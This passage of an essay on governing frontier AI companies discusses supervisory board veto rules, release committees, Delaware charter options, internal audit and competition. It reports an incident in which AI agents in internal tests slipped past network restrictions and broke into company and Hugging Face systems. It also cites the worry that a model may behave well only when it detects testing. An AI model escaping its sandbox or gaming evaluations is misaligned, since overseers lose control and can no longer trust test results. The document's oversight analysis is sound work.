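A list that covered only releases would involve the board too late. By then, the company has paid for training and promised the model to customers, so refusing consent costs the most. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor, may already have determined the outcome. If the board agrees the pass mark in advance, managers will also find it harder to change it after seeing the results.

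The supervisory board's refusal to approve a release has little effect if managers can publish the model anyway. The company could use a technical lock that requires two digital keys to publish a model, one of them held by the board's own staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend two keys for irreversible decisions. They also call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", so the board should rehearse a refusal at least once a year and check that the release halts.

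### Reports that bypass the chief executive

The supervisory board gets four kinds of reports directly. The safety testers send it the results of the agreed tests at the same time as they send them to the chief executive. The head of internal audit reports on whether the company follows its safety policy. Outside evaluators send their full findings, including anything the company removes from the public version. A member of the board's staff collects anonymous warnings from employees and passes on the urgent ones the same day.

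An incident at OpenAI shows why direct reports to the supervisory board may not be enough. Between May and July 2026, agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a United Nations panel's account, write that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Before the audit, engineers reporting directly to supervisors could have told them, at most, about some odd traffic, so a board could have remained uninformed without anyone hiding anything from it.

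The company could require staff to report any unexplained access within two days, and keep each report on the board's agenda until someone has explained the access. That might have brought OpenAI's audit forward by several weeks. It would also produce many false alarms, which 12 part-time supervisors could not sort through, so the board would need a few technical staff of its own whom managers could not hire or dismiss.

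### A vote of eight to four

In the case of the delayed AI model, the four investor members vote for release because a delay would cost $400 million in profit. The four employee members, whose colleagues hold valuable shares, also vote for release. The four mission members vote against it, making the vote 8–4 in favor.

| Rule for approving a release | Votes needed | Result of the 8–4 vote | Who can block a release |
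|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 7 | Approved | Any six members |
| Two-thirds | 8 | Approved | Any five members |
| Three-quarters | 9 | Refused | Any four members |
| Simple majority, including at least two mission members | 7 | Refused | Any six members, or any three mission members |

Even with a two-thirds rule, the mission members cannot block a decision that the other two groups support. To do that, they need either a three-quarters rule or a separate veto.

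The separate veto is harder for managers to defeat. Under the three-quarters rule, they need to win over only one mission member to get nine votes. Suppose each mission member has a 20% chance of giving in to pressure, and each decides independently. The chance that the refusal holds is then:

three-quarters rule: 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

separate veto: 0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ ≈ 82%

The separate veto also makes mistaken refusals more likely. If each of the four mission members independently had a 20% chance of opposing a safe model that everyone else supported, at least three of them would do so about 3% of the time, and all four about 0.2% of the time. Both figures are probably too low, because the four would read the same reports and could all be misled by the same bad test.

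Another problem with a three-quarters rule is that any four members can block anything it covers. Four employee members could refuse a safe release until managers agreed to a pay rise, the hold-up that critics of codetermination feared. If the rule covered the whole safety policy, four investor members could block a stricter one. The separate veto avoids both problems if it applies only to the consent list and a simple majority can always make the safety policy stricter.

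This design still lets three people stop the company's most important product, and they would lose little if they were wrong. A time limit would help. The mission members could stop a release for 30 days, which would cost about $200 million at the rate in the example. To extend the stop, they would need an outside evaluator to confirm that the danger was plausible. Without that confirmation, the ordinary majority would decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest something similar, a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. The evaluator would have great influence over the result, so the foundation should choose and pay it.

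### Can the board keep up with the releases?

German law requires a listed company's supervisory board to meet at least four times a year, or about once every 13 weeks. On 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, a company would release about seven models between quarterly meetings. If each had to wait for a meeting, the average wait would be six and a half weeks. Delaying a model like the one in the example that long would cost about $300 million, even if the model was safe.

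Four meetings is a minimum. Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets directors meet by phone or video. They can also act without a meeting, but only if every director consents in writing, so managers could not skip the discussion by collecting eight signatures by email. A single mission member could force a meeting by withholding consent.

Most releases should not need all 12 board members. The board could set up a standing committee with one member from each group, ready to meet at short notice, and agree in advance which releases go to the committee and which go to the full board.

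| Kind of release | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| No more capable than the last fully reviewed model, and passes every agreed test | The managers, who inform the committee | None |
| More capable, but passes every agreed test | The committee | Three days |
| Fails a test, reaches an agreed danger level, or becomes available for download | The full board | Ten days |

The committee should approve releases only by unanimous vote. If two of its three votes were enough, the investor and employee members could outvote the mission member, as they did on the full board. Any member should be able to send a case to the full board.

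Managers could get around the thresholds by taking small steps. If each new model scores 5% higher than the one before, none of them looks like a large advance, but after seven releases the score has risen by 41%. Each new model is therefore compared with the last one to get a full review, rather than the last one released. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that fixed rules move judgement to whoever defines and measures the trigger, rather than removing it. The board's own staff should do the measuring.

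Committees speed up voting but not testing. Suppose a new model is ready every 12 days and a full review takes one team three weeks. In 12 weeks, the company finishes seven models and the team reviews four, leaving three in the queue. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this kind of backlog "review debt". They want companies to publish how long each model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and what must be complete before the next step. Unless the company in this example hired a second team or released fewer models, the committee would soon be approving models that nobody had properly checked.

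### What Delaware law allows

Delaware law gives a single board of directors the authority to run a company, except where the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. It does not recognise a separate management board, so the easiest way to copy the German model is to have the board of directors serve as the supervisory board. The law lets companies set qualifications for directors, so the charter could bar executives from the board. The executives would run the business under the board's direction.

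| German feature | Closest Delaware version | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors may not manage the company | A board without executives | The directors can still give managers orders |
| Managers have fixed terms and legal protection | Employment contracts | The charter or bylaws must limit dismissal if the company wants similar protection |
| Employees elect supervisors | A share whose holder votes as the staff decide | The company can choose not to have it |
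| Consent list | Voting rules in the charter, or a contract with a shareholder | Shareholders have no automatic right to override a refusal |

The first difference is better for safety, though the directors might get drawn into running the company and end up judging their own decisions.

Delaware law suits the rest of the design fairly well. A charter can let the holders of each class of shares elect their own directors, and only those holders can then remove them without cause. The foundation would hold one class, and an employee trust could hold a single share of another and vote it for the winners of a staff ballot. The charter can also require more than a simple majority, or give some directors more votes than others. If each mission member had two votes, the 8–4 result would become an 8–8 tie and the release would fail. But the mission members would then need only one ally to pass anything,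 so a veto is the more modest solution.

The four mission members could lose their veto in two ways. First, Delaware by default counts only the votes of directors present at the meeting. If two mission members were ill, the other directors could win 8–2, which meets a three-quarters rule. The charter should therefore require three-quarters of all 12 seats. Second, a change to the bylaws could add four seats for investors. The other 12 directors could then outvote the mission members 12–4, which is exactly three-quarters, so the charter should also fix the size of the board.

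The company could instead keep its existing board and give the foundation a contractual right to approve or block a list of decisions. The investment bank Moelis & Company made a similar agreement with its founder before it went public in 2014. The agreement gave him consent rights over 18 categories of corporate action, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). A shareholder sued nine years later. In 2024 Judge Laster called the rule that the board manages the company an "immovable statutory object" and struck down several of the founder's rights, although he accepted that they would have been valid in the charter.

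Delaware's legislature responded within months by allowing companies to sign contracts that require a shareholder's approval for corporate actions, provided that the same terms would be lawful in a charter, as Law360's *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into DExit Debate* explains. In January 2026 the state's supreme court reversed the judge's decision because the shareholder had sued too late. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) notes that shareholders can still challenge how someone uses such a right. A foundation that vetoed a release might therefore have to defend that veto in court.

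The veto would be safer in the company's charter than in a contract, because a court might respond to a breach of contract by awarding the foundation money instead of stopping the release. If the company were a public benefit corporation, the mission members would also have some legal protection for voting against a release, though that status would do little to compel them to do so.

Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. A director who accepted a reassuring summary from the chief executive would probably not be liable even if the summary was wrong. Good faith is harder to claim when the director has also received a report that contradicts the summary, which is another reason to have internal audit and the safety testers report directly to the board.

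German law imposes its system on stock corporations whatever their founders and investors would prefer, and no contract or charter can copy that compulsion. The Delaware company chose its rules and could change them if enough of the people with votes agreed. A foundation with a veto over changes to its own rights would make the rules harder to change, but it could still give in to pressure.

### Internal audit, ethics boards and public records

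Some of these measures would help even a company that kept an ordinary board. The strongest candidate is internal audit, a team inside the company that reports to the board rather than to managers. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) says that the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment.

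Schuett gives four reasons why a company's tests of its own models may mislead. The company may not test for some abilities. Results from a laboratory may not carry over to the real world. The people running the tests may be the ones who built the model and want it released. And a model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Internal auditors could question the choice of tests, sit in on discussions of the results and check whether the company has followed its safety policy in substance or only in form. They could also give whistleblowers someone to talk to inside the company, which matters when the information would be dangerous to publish.

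Schuett concedes that audits slow decisions, that few people know both auditing and AI, and that managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. At Siemens, an executive got the auditors to drop their questions about the secret payments. The consent list partly addresses this influence by protecting the head of internal audit from dismissal. Audit would still complement a supervisory board rather than replace it, because auditors can report that a test is worthless but cannot stop the release.

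Ethics boards, made up of outsiders who advise a company, have a weaker record. In 2019 Google shut one down a week after announcing it, following protests over two of its members. In 2022 nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. Resigning in public was the most forceful thing they could do. An ethics board can still offer knowledge that the directors lack, but its experts would be more useful in overseeing the company's mission if they had votes on the supervisory board.

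A public record of decisions would be cheaper. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that before a company acts on an important decision, it record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker, but challengers' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely. The most useful figure would be the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. A count of vetoes is harder to interpret, because a board that never refuses anything may be timid, or managers may fix problems before asking for its approval.

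A register of this kind would have shown, among other things, whether Anthropic's trustees objected when the company weakened its commitment to pause. But a director who expects to be named publicly may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this danger and would judge decisions by whether they were reasonable at the time, not by how they turned out. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

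A company cannot create a regulator to vet its supervisors. It could ask an outside panel to publish an opinion on each candidate, but the panel could not reject anyone. Even Germany's bank regulator, which can reject candidates, has seldom done so. Fan and Nguyen would instead amend corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. A company could not then abolish the committee, but the committee's effectiveness would still depend on who sat on it and what they were told.

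### Competition from other companies

The most serious objection is that a careful board controls only its own company. If it delays a model and a competitor releases a similar one, the company loses customers and the public may be no safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who favour stronger oversight, also point out that each company can slow only its own work.

The benefit of a delay depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a competitor is about to release a model that also carries a 1% risk of a $100 billion disaster.

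| Type of risk | Risk if both release | Risk if only the competitor releases | Expected damage that a delay prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model might cause a disaster by itself | 1.99% | 1% | $990 million |
| An attacker needs help from either model | 1% | 1% | Nothing |

If each model could cause a disaster independently, the delay is still worth much more than the $400 million it costs. If the danger is an attacker who can use either model, the delay achieves nothing unless the competitor waits too. The objection is therefore strong for some kinds of misuse and much weaker for accidents, stolen models and systems that escape their developers' control. It is also weak against measures that barely slow a company down, such as protecting the head of safety testing.

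A supervisory board could also make agreements between companies more credible. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a contract that would let an outside body stop certain training runs and releases. It would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed, so no company would have to slow down alone. Each would still worry that the others might cheat, especially if their chief executives could reverse the promise whenever it became expensive. A company whose mission members could block such a reversal would be a more reliable partner. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract would bind only companies that chose to sign it, and that a company facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. They expect lasting oversight of the most powerful systems to need legislation.
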